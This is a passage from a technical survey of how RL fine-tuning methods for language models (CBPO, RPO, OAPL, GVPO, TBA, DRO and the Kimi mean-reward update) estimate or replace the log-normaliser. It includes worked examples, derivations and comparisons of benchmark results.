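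The methods are about equally accurate. A*-PO's 1.6-point lead on MATH500 is within the sampling error of a 500-question test, and GRPO or REBEL scored slightly higher at the smaller model sizes. In the long-response experiment, A*-PO averaged 21.6% on four sets of competition problems and PPO averaged 21.5%, but PPO solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (55.0% against 50.8%). A*-PO's lower KL divergence is weak evidence of better optimisation, because PPO and GRPO ran with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of A*-PO's.

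### One target for every source of data

Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO), the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses a stored estimate to learn from responses of any origin, which was the original motivation for the squared residual. It samples 24 reference responses per prompt, stores log Ẑ(x), and puts every scored response into one permanent buffer. The buffer holds demonstrations from a stronger model (two correct and one wrong per prompt), the reference responses, and all new and earlier rollouts. Every response to a prompt uses the same stored estimate. Since most of the data are off-policy, log Ẑ(x) has to be the regression's actual normaliser, and CBPO uses β = 0.2 in both the estimate and the regression.

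Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on different parts of this data. The scores are average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, over 32 attempts per question and five training runs.

| Training data | Strongest baseline | Baseline score | CBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and reference responses | DPO | 37.03 | 38.30 |
| Current rollouts | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 41.37 | 41.84 |
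| Reference responses, current and past rollouts | TBRM, a value-based method | 42.31 | 42.69 |
| All sources | BRIDGE, which combines supervised and reinforcement learning | 43.10 | 44.57 |

CBPO leads in every row, but its smallest leads may be due to chance. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat BRIDGE by 2.34 points but TBRM by only 0.04. The paper reports standard deviations across runs of 0.01 to 0.02 points for CBPO's averages, but random variation in the 32 sampled answers should by itself produce more than that, probably a few tenths of a point.

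A further comparison separates the effect of the regression from that of the extra data. Supervised training followed by DAPO scored 42.24, and CBPO scored 42.37 with the same correct demonstrations and number of fresh rollouts. Adding wrong demonstrations raised CBPO's score to 42.70, also training on the reference responses raised it to 43.08, and keeping all earlier rollouts raised it to 44.57. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from data that the stored normaliser makes usable and the usual two-stage pipeline discards.

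In single runs, CBPO restricted to current rollouts scored 41.82 and A*-PO 41.34. With all sources, CBPO scored 44.57 and AGRO, a regression method that uses a group average in place of the normaliser, scored 43.21.

The number of reference samples matters more for CBPO than for A*-PO. With the training data held fixed, raising it from 8 to 16, 24 and 32 improved CBPO's average score from 42.4 to 44.2, 44.6 and 45.3, whereas A*-PO's accuracy levelled off at 8 samples. Theory predicts this difference, since most of CBPO's data are off-policy. However, these ablations used one training run per setting, and the two papers used different models.

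With a fixed budget of 40 generated responses per prompt, each reference sample leaves one fewer response for rollouts. Using 24 reference samples gave the best score, 44.6, compared with 37.2 for 8 and 42.3 for 32. These runs also differed in when training started and how many updates followed each round of sampling, so the scores do not isolate the effect of a better estimate. The run with 24 reference samples took 119 GPU hours in total, almost the same as DAPO's 118 and about half of PPO's 233.

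### Reused samples and truncated sampling

CBPO trains on the same reference responses that it uses to estimate Z(x), so a correct response raises the estimate in its own target. In the running example at β = 0.2, log Z is 2.76. With 24 samples, log Ẑ averages 2.96 in the targets of correct responses and 2.45 in the targets of wrong ones. This difference shrinks the gap between the target log-ratios of correct and wrong responses from 5 to about 4.5.

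A leave-one-out estimate, computed from the other 23 responses, averages about 2.48 in both cases. This restores the gap of 5 on average and leaves only the usual downward bias from taking the logarithm. Cheng and colleagues derive this correction, but in their algorithm they store a single estimate per prompt and accept the dependence, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Top-p sampling causes an error that more samples cannot remove. At each step, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p, and renormalises, so Ẑ converges to the normaliser of the truncated policy instead of the full one. If truncation raised the accuracy in the running example from 10% to 15%, log Ẑ would converge to 3.14 at β = 0.2, which is 0.38 too high. Cheng and colleagues bound the error by log(1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)τ), where τ is the total variation distance between the truncated and full distributions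 over whole responses. At β = 0.2, even τ = 0.05 allows an error of 2.1, and setting p = 0.95 does not keep τ that small, because the truncation applies at every token. They therefore sample reference responses at temperature 1 without truncation. Their later rollouts do use p = 0.95, but this does not affect the stored estimate.

### Estimating from an existing dataset

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, avoid sampling from the reference policy altogether. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), is meant for datasets that already contain several scored responses per prompt. It computes

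Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

over the responses in the dataset, and uses the result in the squared residual. The aim is to replace the value network of an earlier method, DRO.

This formula has the same form as the definition of Z(x), but it sums over only the dataset's few responses to x. Setting the residual to zero makes the target probability of each response its own term divided by Ẑ(x). These targets sum to one, which leaves no probability for any other response.

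In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model writes the correct answer A 10% of the time, and the wrong answers B and C 30% and 60% of the time. If the dataset contains only A and B, RPO's target at β = 0.5 is 71% for A, 29% for B and 0% for C. The true target is 45% for A, 18% for B and 37% for C.

With real text the error is far larger. Suppose a prompt has four responses, each with a log-probability of −100 under the reference model and a reward near zero. Then log Ẑ is −98.6, and every response has a target log-ratio of about 98.6 plus its reward. Faye and colleagues standardise rewards to unit variance and use β = 1, so rewards change these targets by only a few percent, and early training amounts to imitating all four responses, good and bad.

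Replacing the sum with a plain average of exp(r/β) would fix this problem, but the average estimates Z(x) only if the responses come from the reference policy. In the running example with β = 0.5, if a stronger model wrote the responses and half are correct, the log of the average converges to 1.43, while the true log-normaliser is 0.494. Training would then push every response's probability down too far, and more data would not help. Importance sampling would correct the average, but it needs each response's probability under the policy that wrote it, which datasets rarely record.

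The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt from a variety of models. RPO's answers beat DRO's in 85% to 90% of in-domain comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The estimate of Z probably doesn't explain this, since removing it from a Llama 3 8B run lowered the win rate against supervised training only from 89.1% to 87.0%. In another ablation, Faye and colleagues kept 25% of the responses, which leaves one per prompt. Ẑ(x) is then π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β), so the reward cancels and the target probability of that response is 1. The Llama model trained this way still beat supervised training 85.4% of the time. Keeping 75% of the responses gave a higher GPT-4o win rate than keeping all of them on each of the six models, although the automatic metrics were slightly worse.

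### Estimating again after each round

A stored estimate applies to only one reference policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach for systems that generate responses and train at the same time. In these systems, the copy of the model that generates text lags behind the copy being trained. Even with identical weights, the two copies can assign different probabilities to the same text because they run on different software.

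OAPL uses the lagging copy as the reference policy. The trainer samples a group of responses from it, computes V̂(x) from that group as in A*-PO, and regresses the log-ratio between the trained policy and the lagging copy onto r(x,y) − V̂(x). After a fixed number of updates, the trainer copies the new weights to the generator and empties the buffer. Every group therefore comes from the policy that defines its normaliser, a condition RPO doesn't meet. This means that OAPL, unlike CBPO, can't keep old rollouts. It also uses each group both to estimate the value and to train, which brings back the leave-one-out problem.

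OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it matched DeepCoder, a model trained with a modified GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. In the coding runs, the generator lagged the policy by up to 400 gradient updates. Ritter and colleagues attribute OAPL's stability to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the generator, whereas GRPO's clipping cannot undo a step that has gone too far. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves within each round, and nothing in the objective keeps the final policy close to the original model.

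### Prompts the reference model rarely solves

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the reference model can never solve a prompt, Z(x) is exactly 1 and the estimate is exact. The target policy then equals the reference, so there is nothing to learn under the KL penalty. Z(x) is difficult to estimate when the success rate is small but positive. The table uses CBPO's temperature, β = 0.2. When every sample is wrong, log Ẑ is 0, so the size of the error is log Z(x), shown in the second column.

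| Reference accuracy | True log Z | All 8 samples wrong | All 24 samples wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.76 | 43% | 8% |
| 3% | 1.69 | 78% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 92% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 99% | 98% |

At this temperature, prompts with an accuracy of a few percent are the most troublesome, because a batch with no correct responses is likely and the resulting error is still large. A lucky success causes an overestimate instead. For a prompt with 0.1% accuracy, one correct response in 24 gives a log Ẑ of 1.97, which is 1.83 too high.

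Such prompts are common in Cheng and colleagues' data, where the reference model produced at most one correct response in 24 for 37% of the 16,254 prompts. Their 95% confidence bounds on the error in log Z average 2.9 for this group, compared with 0.15 for prompts with 24 correct responses. Demonstrations supply correct answers to these prompts, but the regression, unlike supervised training, limits how much the model can gain from each. At β = 0.2 the target log-ratio is at most 5, so a correct solution with a log-probability of −300 under the reference model has a target log-probability of at most −295.

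Brantley and colleagues suggest dropping every prompt whose N reference responses are all wrong, on the grounds that reinforcement learning is unlikely to solve it. With N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest MATH500 accuracy in that ablation. The filter is crude, since it also removes 43% of prompts that the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time. The prompts of this kind that remain each had at least one correct response among the eight, so their average V̂ at β₁ = 0.5 is too high, at 0.36 instead of the true 0.247. That error would be a problem for a regression on stored data, though not for on-policy training.

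OAPL handles these prompts better. If every response in a group is wrong, V̂ and each response's target log-ratio are 0, so the group produces no update at the start of a round. The prompt stays in the dataset, and a later version of the policy may solve it often enough to give a useful estimate.

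## Replacing the log-normaliser with a group average

A trainer can compute a substitute for log Z(x) from the current update's rollout group, with almost no extra computation, instead of storing an estimate before training. Averaging r/β minus the log-ratio over the group leaves the target policy unchanged. Averaging only the reward, as in the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, is simpler but changes the target.

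### The log-variance loss

Write h(y) for the log-ratio. At the target policy, r(x,y)/β − h(y) equals log Z(x) for every response. For any other policy this quantity varies between responses, and a group of G responses has the average

c = (1/G) Σ_j [r(x,y_j)/β − h(y_j)].

Putting c in place of log Z(x) in the squared residual gives the loss

L = (1/G) Σ_i (h(y_i) − r(x,y_i)/β + c)².

L is the variance of h − r/β within the group. The true residual, h − r/β + log Z(x), differs from h − r/β only by a constant, so its group variance is also L, even though the trainer never computes log Z(x).

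In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) studied this log-variance loss for variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a Bayesian posterior. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, π* is the posterior and Z(x) is the probability of the evidence.

As an estimate of log Z(x), c can be poor. Each term equals log Z(x) − log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)), so if the responses come from a sampling policy μ, the expected value of c is

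E[c] = log Z(x) − KL(μ || π*) + KL(μ || π).

On-policy, the last term is zero and c is too low on average by KL(π || π*). This gap closes as the policy approaches the target. In the running example at β = 0.1, c averages 1 at the start of training, while log Z is 7.70. Off-policy, c can be too high. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, a dataset split equally between the correct answer A and the wrong answer B gives c = 1 at the start, while log Z is 0.494.

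The loss can still have the right minimum because c changes with the policy, and it also avoids the bias of log Ẑ. If the variance is divided by G − 1 instead of G, its expected value is the same for every group size of two or more. Small groups make the gradient noisier without moving the minimum.

### The gradient on-policy

Richter and colleagues prove that when the responses come from the current policy, half the variance has the same gradient as KL(π || π*). This holds whether or not the software also differentiates c, because the deviations from the group average sum to zero.

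Dividing by G − 1 makes the estimate identical to leave-one-out REINFORCE with the KL penalty included in the reward, because it cancels the factor of (G − 1)/G that comes from including a response's own reward in the average. With on-policy data, the log-variance loss is therefore a convenient way to implement an existing policy gradient, and its advantage over that method has to come from off-policy data.

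Richter and colleagues also argue that the group average is close to the baseline that minimises variance. They bound the gap between the two relative to the size of the average, and show that the bound shrinks when KL(π || π*) is very large or very small. This relative gap is an awkward measure, because adding a constant to every reward changes the average but not the gap itself. For the policy with a single logit at 10% accuracy, the variance-minimising baseline at the start of training is 0.9 and the average reward is 0.1, so the gap is eight times the average.

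### Variance as a sum of pairwise differences

Write δ_i for the residual of response i and δ̄ for the group average. Then

Σ_i (δ_i − δ̄)² = (1/(2G)) Σ_i Σ_j (δ_i − δ_j)².

To prove this, we can write δ_i − δ_j as (δ_i − δ̄) − (δ_j − δ̄) and square it. Summing the two squared terms over all i and j gives 2G Σ_i (δ_i − δ̄)². The cross term sums to zero because the deviations from the mean δ̄ sum to zero.

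The log-variance loss is therefore REBEL's squared difference, averaged over every pair in the group and rescaled. A group of 16 contains 120 distinct pairs, but the trainer needs only 16 log-ratios.

Suppose a group of four has one correct response at β = 0.5, and training is just starting. The values of h − r/β are −2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.5, the deviations are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the squared deviations add up to 3. Three of the six pairs differ by 2, so the squared differences, counting each pair once, add up to 12. Dividing 12 by G = 4 gives the same 3.

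If all responses in a group have the same reward, the loss is zero at the start of training and later pulls their log-ratios together. For two correct responses with log-ratios of 3 and 1, it lowers the first and raises the second, which moves their relative probabilities back towards the reference model's. GRPO without a KL penalty has zero gradient on such a group.

### A unique optimum, if the samples cover everything

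In *GVPO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) prove that π* is the only minimiser of the log-variance loss whenever the sampling policy gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce. If the variance is zero, the residual is the same for every response, so π is a constant multiple of π*. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the constant is 1.

The theorem averages over all responses and assumes that the network can represent π*. A softmax satisfies the condition on the sampling policy, but a response that never appears in the data does not affect training, as with C in the dataset that contains only A and B.

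| Constant c (off-policy, β = 0.5) | First update to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.494 (log Z) | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 1 (group average) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

With the group average, A's logit rises, B's falls by the same amount, and C's does not change. Continued training ends at 27.7% accuracy, the same as DPO with separate logits, while the target's accuracy is 45.1%. The policy that collapsed onto C also has zero loss, because its log-ratios for A and B differ by the right amount. The loss therefore shares DPO's weakness of not determining the level of the log-ratios.

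The theorem identifies the unique minimum but doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network will find it. The 2025 paper is therefore wrong to say that uniqueness guarantees convergence to the optimal policy. *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the paper, more cautiously describes the result as providing a well-defined optimisation target.

### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

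*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-variance loss so that generation and training can run at the same time. Trajectory balance is another name for the squared residual. It comes from work on GFlowNets, networks trained to sample objects in proportion to a given score. The original version learns the normaliser, as GFlowRL does, but Bartoldson and colleagues use the group average instead.

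The TBA system assigns one GPU to training and the rest to generation. The generating GPUs hold slightly outdated copies of the policy and collect scored responses. Every k updates, these responses go into a shared buffer and the generators receive the new weights. For each prompt, the trainer draws from the latest additions with probability m, and otherwise from the whole buffer, sometimes favouring high rewards. The loss uses 20 responses per prompt to reduce noise.

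On GSM8K, TBA raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three runs, in 82 minutes on four A100 GPUs. This was about 50 times as fast as VinePPO, a PPO variant with comparable accuracy, although the researchers estimated VinePPO's time from its published time per step. TBA was also 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous version of DPO built for speed, and 1.8 percentage points more accurate. In a summarisation test with a 410-million-parameter model, TBA had a win rate of 0.86, the same as PPO's and close to online DPO's 0.85.

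They also used TBA to train models to find prompts that provoke harmful output from another model. TBA was seven times as fast as a synchronous GFlowNet method, but it used four GPUs instead of one. Its prompts were less varied, with an average cosine distance of 0.42 compared with 0.65. On 64 GPUs, the distance rose to 0.49, and TBA was about four times as fast as the synchronous method.

The loss accepts data of any age in theory, but fresh data worked better in the experiments. On GSM8K, m was 0.95 and k was 2, so 95% of prompts used responses that were at most three updates old. More frequent synchronisation also helped. On the summarisation task, the win rate was 0.67 at m = 0.4, 0.82 at m = 0.5 and 0.80 at m = 0.6. Lowering the final β improved GSM8K accuracy until training became unstable at around 0.003. With k = 4, training was already unstable at a final β of 0.004.

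### GVPO

Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same loss from its gradient. Many training methods multiply each response's ∇ log π(y|x) by some weight. If the weights within a group sum to zero, any constant that all the responses share, including β log Z(x), drops out. Group variance policy optimisation (GVPO) uses the weights

w_i = (r_i − r̄) − β(h_i − h̄),

where r̄ and h̄ are the group averages. In the group of four above, the weights start at 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. The correct response's weight shrinks as its log-ratio rises above the others, and all the weights are zero once the log-ratios differ by r/β.

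The method refreshes π_ref every round, so the values of 1/β add up across rounds that reach their optimum, as Zhang and colleagues also prove in the 2026 paper. Seventy such rounds at their setting of β = 0.1 would be equivalent to a single round with β = 0.0014, so the penalty stabilises individual rounds but does little to keep the final policy close to the original model.

The table compares GVPO with GRPO. The first three rows are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last is an average over five categories of Reasoning Gym, a collection of more than 100 reasoning tasks.

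| Starting model | GRPO | GVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ten random seeds | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Reasoning Gym | 33.0 | 44.2 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, GVPO also scored higher than GSPO (49.3), a variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per response. In the comparison over ten seeds, which is the most reliable, GVPO's advantage over GRPO is only 1.2 points. GVPO was ahead on all five benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, so the gain is probably real but smaller than the first row suggests.

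Expanding the square splits the loss into a reward term, the variance of log π, and the covariance of log π with log π_ref. Removing either the variance or the covariance reduced every score to zero. The variance limits how far the policy can exaggerate the differences in probability between responses under the reference model, and without the covariance, the loss pushes all the sampled responses towards equal probability, however unlikely they are under the reference model. Removing both terms was less harmful, but training still diverged after about a tenth of the run.

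In a summarisation test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 100 prompts, human raters preferred GVPO's summaries 66% of the time and DPO's 34%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of comparing a whole group, because DPO used only which summary scored higher, while GVPO also used the size of the difference.

### Distillation, where the normaliser is already known

The 2026 paper applies the same loss to on-policy distillation. If β = 1 and the reward is log π_t(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π_t is the teacher policy, then the target policy is the teacher and the residual is log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x). The normaliser is Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × π_t(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1, so there is no unknown term to remove. When the data are on-policy, the only effect of subtracting the group average is to reduce noise.

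Unknown normalisers reappear when Zhang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio between student and teacher by a positive weight f(x,y), because their extended objective compares distributions proportional to π^f and π_t^f. The ratio of these normalisers is the same for every response, so it cancels from the group variance.

The optimum is still the teacher. Zero variance means that f(x,y) log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) equals a constant C, so π(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(C/f(x,y)). The sum of these probabilities rises with C and equals one only at C = 0, where π = π_t. Dividing by length is therefore safer here than in FlowRL, where it changes the target. Here the weight multiplies the whole residual, which is still zero when the policy matches the teacher.

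A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained using GVPO with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and the weight 1/|y|^α averaged 35.4 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.8 for a policy gradient and 26.2 for MiniLLM, an earlier distillation method. The policy gradient baseline had no length weighting, and its responses kept getting shorter during training. GVPO generally did worse with α at 0 or 0.25 than at larger values, so the length weighting probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

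### The mean reward as a substitute

The Kimi update leaves the log-ratios out of the average and replaces log Z(x) with r̄/β, where r̄ is the mean reward under the sampling policy. This is the first term in the expansion of log Z(x) at large β. The regression target for the log-ratio becomes (r − r̄)/β. The previous policy is both π_ref and the sampling policy, so the log-ratios are zero at the start of each round. The group averages with and without them are then equal, but begin to differ as the policy changes.

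In the running example at β = 0.1, r̄/β is 1 and log Z is 7.70. The target log-ratio for a correct answer is (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9, which would multiply its probability by e⁹, or about 8,100. Correct answers already make up 10% of the output, so no policy can multiply their total probability by more than 10. The target for a wrong answer is −1, which would multiply its probability by about 0.37. No policy can meet both targets, because its probabilities would add up to about 811 instead of 1.

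The log-variance loss avoids this conflict because its average includes the log-ratios. At π*, the mean log-ratio over reference responses is −6.70. Subtracting it from r̄/β = 1 gives 7.70, the correct log-normaliser.

### What the mean-reward update converges to

Xu and colleagues find the policy that best fits these impossible targets. They minimise

½ E[(h(y) − (r(x,y) − r̄)/β)²], with y drawn from π_ref,

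subject to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, which is E[exp(h(y))] = 1 under π_ref. With a Lagrange multiplier, written here as κ, the condition for a minimum is

h(y) = (r(x,y) − r̄)/β − κ exp(h(y)).

The unknown h(y) appears both on its own and in an exponent. The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind. For z ≥ 0, W(z) is the number w that satisfies w exp(w) = z, and the solution is

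h(y) = (r(x,y) − r̄)/β − W(κ exp((r(x,y) − r̄)/β)).

The constraint determines κ, which is 0.937 in the running example at β = 0.1. For a correct answer, W(0.937 e⁹) is 6.99, so the log-ratio is 2.01 and the probability rises by a factor of 7.46. For a wrong answer, W(0.937 e⁻¹) is 0.265, so the log-ratio is −1.26 and the probability is multiplied by 0.282. The new probabilities sum to 0.1 × 7.46 + 0.9 × 0.282 = 1, and 75% of the new policy's answers are correct, compared with 99.96% under the exact update.

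The difference between the two updates depends strongly on how often the current policy succeeds.

| Accuracy before the update (β = 0.1) | After the exact update | After the mean-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

For small β, Xu and colleagues show that the mean-reward update multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by about exp(−p/β), where p is the current accuracy. The exact update multiplies it by about exp(−1/β)/p. The mean-reward update is slower, but it may need only one or two extra rounds. If each round reaches its optimum, a second round raises accuracy from 75% to above 99.9% on the 10% prompt, and from 26% to 95% on the 1% prompt.

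### The added χ² penalty

The same policy is the exact optimum of a different objective:

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) − (κβ/2) χ²(π || π_ref),

where χ² is the average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² over responses from π_ref. Differentiating this objective gives the same condition as the regression, with κ exp(h(y)) coming from the χ² term. The squared ratio makes large increases in probability expensive, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

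In the running example, the weight κβ/2 is 0.047. Under the combined objective, the mean-reward solution scores 0.411 and the exact target scores 0.349. Without the χ² term, the mean-reward solution scores 0.628 and the exact target scores 0.770.

For 0/1 rewards, the χ² weight approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β falls, so this penalty remains even when the nominal KL penalty is tiny. The weight is small when p is small, which might seem to contradict the cautious updates on hard prompts. But raising a low accuracy also requires large probability ratios. Moving from accuracy p to accuracy a, with relative probabilities unchanged among correct and among wrong answers, gives

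χ² = (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

Multiplying by the limiting weight gives a penalty of (a − p)²/2. The reward minus this penalty is a − (a − p)²/2, whose slope at a = 1 is p. Near perfect accuracy, a small gain in accuracy therefore increases this quantity only p times as much as it would without the penalty, which is why p/β replaces 1/β in the exponent.

Unlike the log-variance loss, the mean-reward loss also fixes the level of the log-ratios. For the dataset with equal numbers of A and B at β = 0.5, its targets are +1 for A and −1 for B. A policy can meet them exactly by giving A 27%, B 11% and C 62%. Its accuracy is still below the target policy's 45%, but the policy that collapsed onto C, which had zero log-variance loss, would have a large mean-reward loss.

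### Comparison with a sampled normaliser

The obvious alternative is to estimate log Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over the rollout group. Xu and colleagues compare the two approaches using leave-one-out estimates from n samples. For 0/1 rewards and small β, the squared errors in the regression targets, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Substitute for log Z(x) | n well below 1/p | n well above 1/p |
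|---|---|---|
| Sampled log-normaliser | the smaller of 1/β² and p exp(2/β)/n | (1 − p)/(pn) |
| Mean reward, sampling error only | p(1 − p)/(β²n) + 1/(β²n²) | p(1 − p)/(β²n) |

In the running example, the threshold of 1/p is 10 samples, but the typical errors of the two estimates still differ greatly at 16 samples. At β = 0.1, the typical error is 3.3 for the sampled log-normaliser and 0.75 for r̄/β as an estimate of its own expected value.

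Using the mean reward also introduces a systematic error, because even its exact value gives targets that no policy can meet. In a first analysis, this leaves an error term that doesn't vanish with more samples. A refined analysis removes that term by including the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The part of the policy's error that comes from estimating the mean reward then falls roughly as (p/β²)√(p/n) + 1/(β²n²), but the policy converges to the optimum under the χ² penalty rather than to π*.

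With enough samples, the mean reward can be noisier than the sampled log-normaliser. Well above the threshold, its squared sampling error is p²/β² times as large, or 2,500 times for an accuracy of p = 50% and β = 0.01. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's accuracy but leave this for future work.

In the running example, a third of groups of 16 have exactly one correct response, and these groups show where the sampled version goes wrong.

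| Leave-one-out target at β = 0.1 | Sampled log-normaliser | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| The correct response | +10 | +10 |
| Each of the 15 wrong responses | −7.29 | −0.67 |

Both methods overshoot on the correct response because the other 15 all have a reward of zero. But for each wrong response, using the sampled log-normaliser makes the target probability about 1,500 times lower, while using the mean reward roughly halves it.

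This matches Xu and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The version with a sampled normaliser was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, while the mean-reward version remained stable. The largest drops in log-probability were also smaller with the mean reward, and they grew as accuracy improved, as the factor exp(−p/β) predicts.

### Accuracy and speed

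In the main experiments, each batch contained 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the trainer made 16 updates before generating new responses. The scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.49 | not run |
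| Mean reward, best β | 19.58 | 44.01 |

The mean-reward update performs much better than GRPO on both models. On the larger one, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, GSPO does equally well. The mean-reward update's lead over GRPO there may therefore be due more to GRPO's known instability on such models than to a special advantage of regression.

The lead over the on-policy gradient on the smaller model is within the variation between settings. The mean-reward update scored 19.58 at β = 0.005, 17.55 at 0.01 and 19.58 again at 0.02. (Rewards in these experiments were 1 and −1, so these values correspond to half as much on the 0/1 scale.)

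The clearer benefit over on-policy training is speed. Xu and colleagues report a 4.6-fold speedup, from 0.0569 to 0.0126 milliseconds per token. Generation time fell from 0.0512 to 0.0062 milliseconds per token, while update time rose slightly, so the speedup comes from generating responses in larger batches. GRPO could also use larger batches, but with 16 updates per batch it was less accurate than the on-policy gradient. The experiments did not include the log-variance loss, so they do not show whether the χ² penalty trains better than a group average that preserves π*.

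## Learning the normaliser with a network

A trainer can fit log Z(x) instead of calculating it. A second network with parameters φ, trained together with the policy, takes the prompt and outputs a single number, log Z_φ(x). This works even when each prompt has only one response, and the output is available before the model writes anything. While the policy is still changing, however, the network learns the average of r/β minus the log-ratio, which can be far below the true log Z(x).

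### From path consistency to trajectory balance

The joint loss is the squared residual with the network's output in place of the log-normaliser:

L = ½ E[(h(y) − r(x,y)/β + log Z_φ(x))²], with y drawn from μ,

where h(y) is the log-ratio and μ is any sampling policy. Multiplying the bracket by ∇ log π(y|x) gives the policy's gradient, and multiplying it by ∇ log Z_φ(x) gives the network's. If the bracket is positive on average for a prompt, gradient descent lowers the network's output for that prompt.

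Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues introduced a more general version in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, path consistency learning, has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the optimal policy satisfies

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+d}) = Σ_i [r(s_i,a_i) − β log π*(a_i|s_i)]

for every stretch of d steps, where the sum runs over those steps. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, using both new attempts and old ones from a buffer. For a language model, the stretch can be the whole response. Adding β log π_ref(y|x) to the reward turns the entropy bonus into the KL penalty, and the soft value after the last token is zero. This leaves V*(x) = r(x,y) − β h(y), which is the condition for a zero residual.

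Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar loss in *Trajectory balance*. They were training GFlowNets to build objects such as molecules step by step, each with probability proportional to a score R. Their condition is

Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R × (product of backward probabilities).

The backward probabilities are needed because several sequences of steps can build the same molecule. Left-to-right text can be built in only one order, so the product of its backward probabilities is 1. Setting R = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) and taking logarithms again gives the condition for a zero residual.

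A GFlowNet without a prompt has only one Z, so a single trainable number is enough. Liu and colleagues note that Flow of Reasoning, an early application of GFlowNets to language models, still used one number for all prompts. A single number fits poorly when prompts differ in difficulty, and therefore in log Z.

### Direct reward optimisation

Richemond and colleagues designed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for logs of user feedback, where each prompt usually has one response and one rating. A group average is useless here because, with a single response, the average is that response's own r/β − h(y), so the residual is always zero. A network can instead learn the normaliser from similar prompts.

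DRO's network outputs the soft value V_φ(x) = β log Z_φ(x), and the loss is

L = ½ E[(r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − β h(y))²], with y drawn from μ.

Its two gradients are

∇_φ L = E[(V_φ(x) − r(x,y) + β h(y)) ∇V_φ(x)],

∇_θ L = −β E[(r(x,y) − V_φ(x)) ∇ log π(y|x) − (β/2) ∇h(y)²],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The first term of the policy's gradient looks like REINFORCE with V_φ as the baseline, and the second pulls the log-ratio back towards zero. Since the data are off-policy, V_φ affects the expected update as well as its variance.

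The two networks don't have to satisfy any constraint during training. Richemond and colleagues prove that π* and V* are the only pair with zero loss, provided that the data and the reference policy cover the same responses. As with the log-variance loss, the proof relies on the probabilities summing to one, which here forces V to be β log Z(x). They also show that replacing the network V with a single constant would still recover π* if the best V were the same for every prompt.

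In practice the loss is badly scaled. Its curvature is 1 with respect to V but β² with respect to log π, a difference of 100 times at β = 0.1. Richemond and colleagues therefore multiply the policy's gradient by 1/β, which they found worked better. (The box that summarises their algorithm also drops β from the second term. Taken literally, that would train the policy at a temperature of 1, so it is probably a misprint.)

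In reported tests on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO significantly outperformed KTO. This is a fair test of learning from single ratings, but it is weak evidence about the value network because the two methods use different losses. Faye and colleagues' RPO, which has no value network, later beat DRO on the same dataset in most comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

### What the network learns

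Suppose the policy stays fixed while the network trains to convergence. Setting the derivative of L with respect to log Z_φ(x) to zero gives

log Z_φ(x) = E[r(x,y)/β − h(y)], with y drawn from μ.

This is the expected value of the group average in the log-variance loss. On-policy, it equals J(π)/β, so even a perfectly trained network would output too low a value until the policy reached the target.

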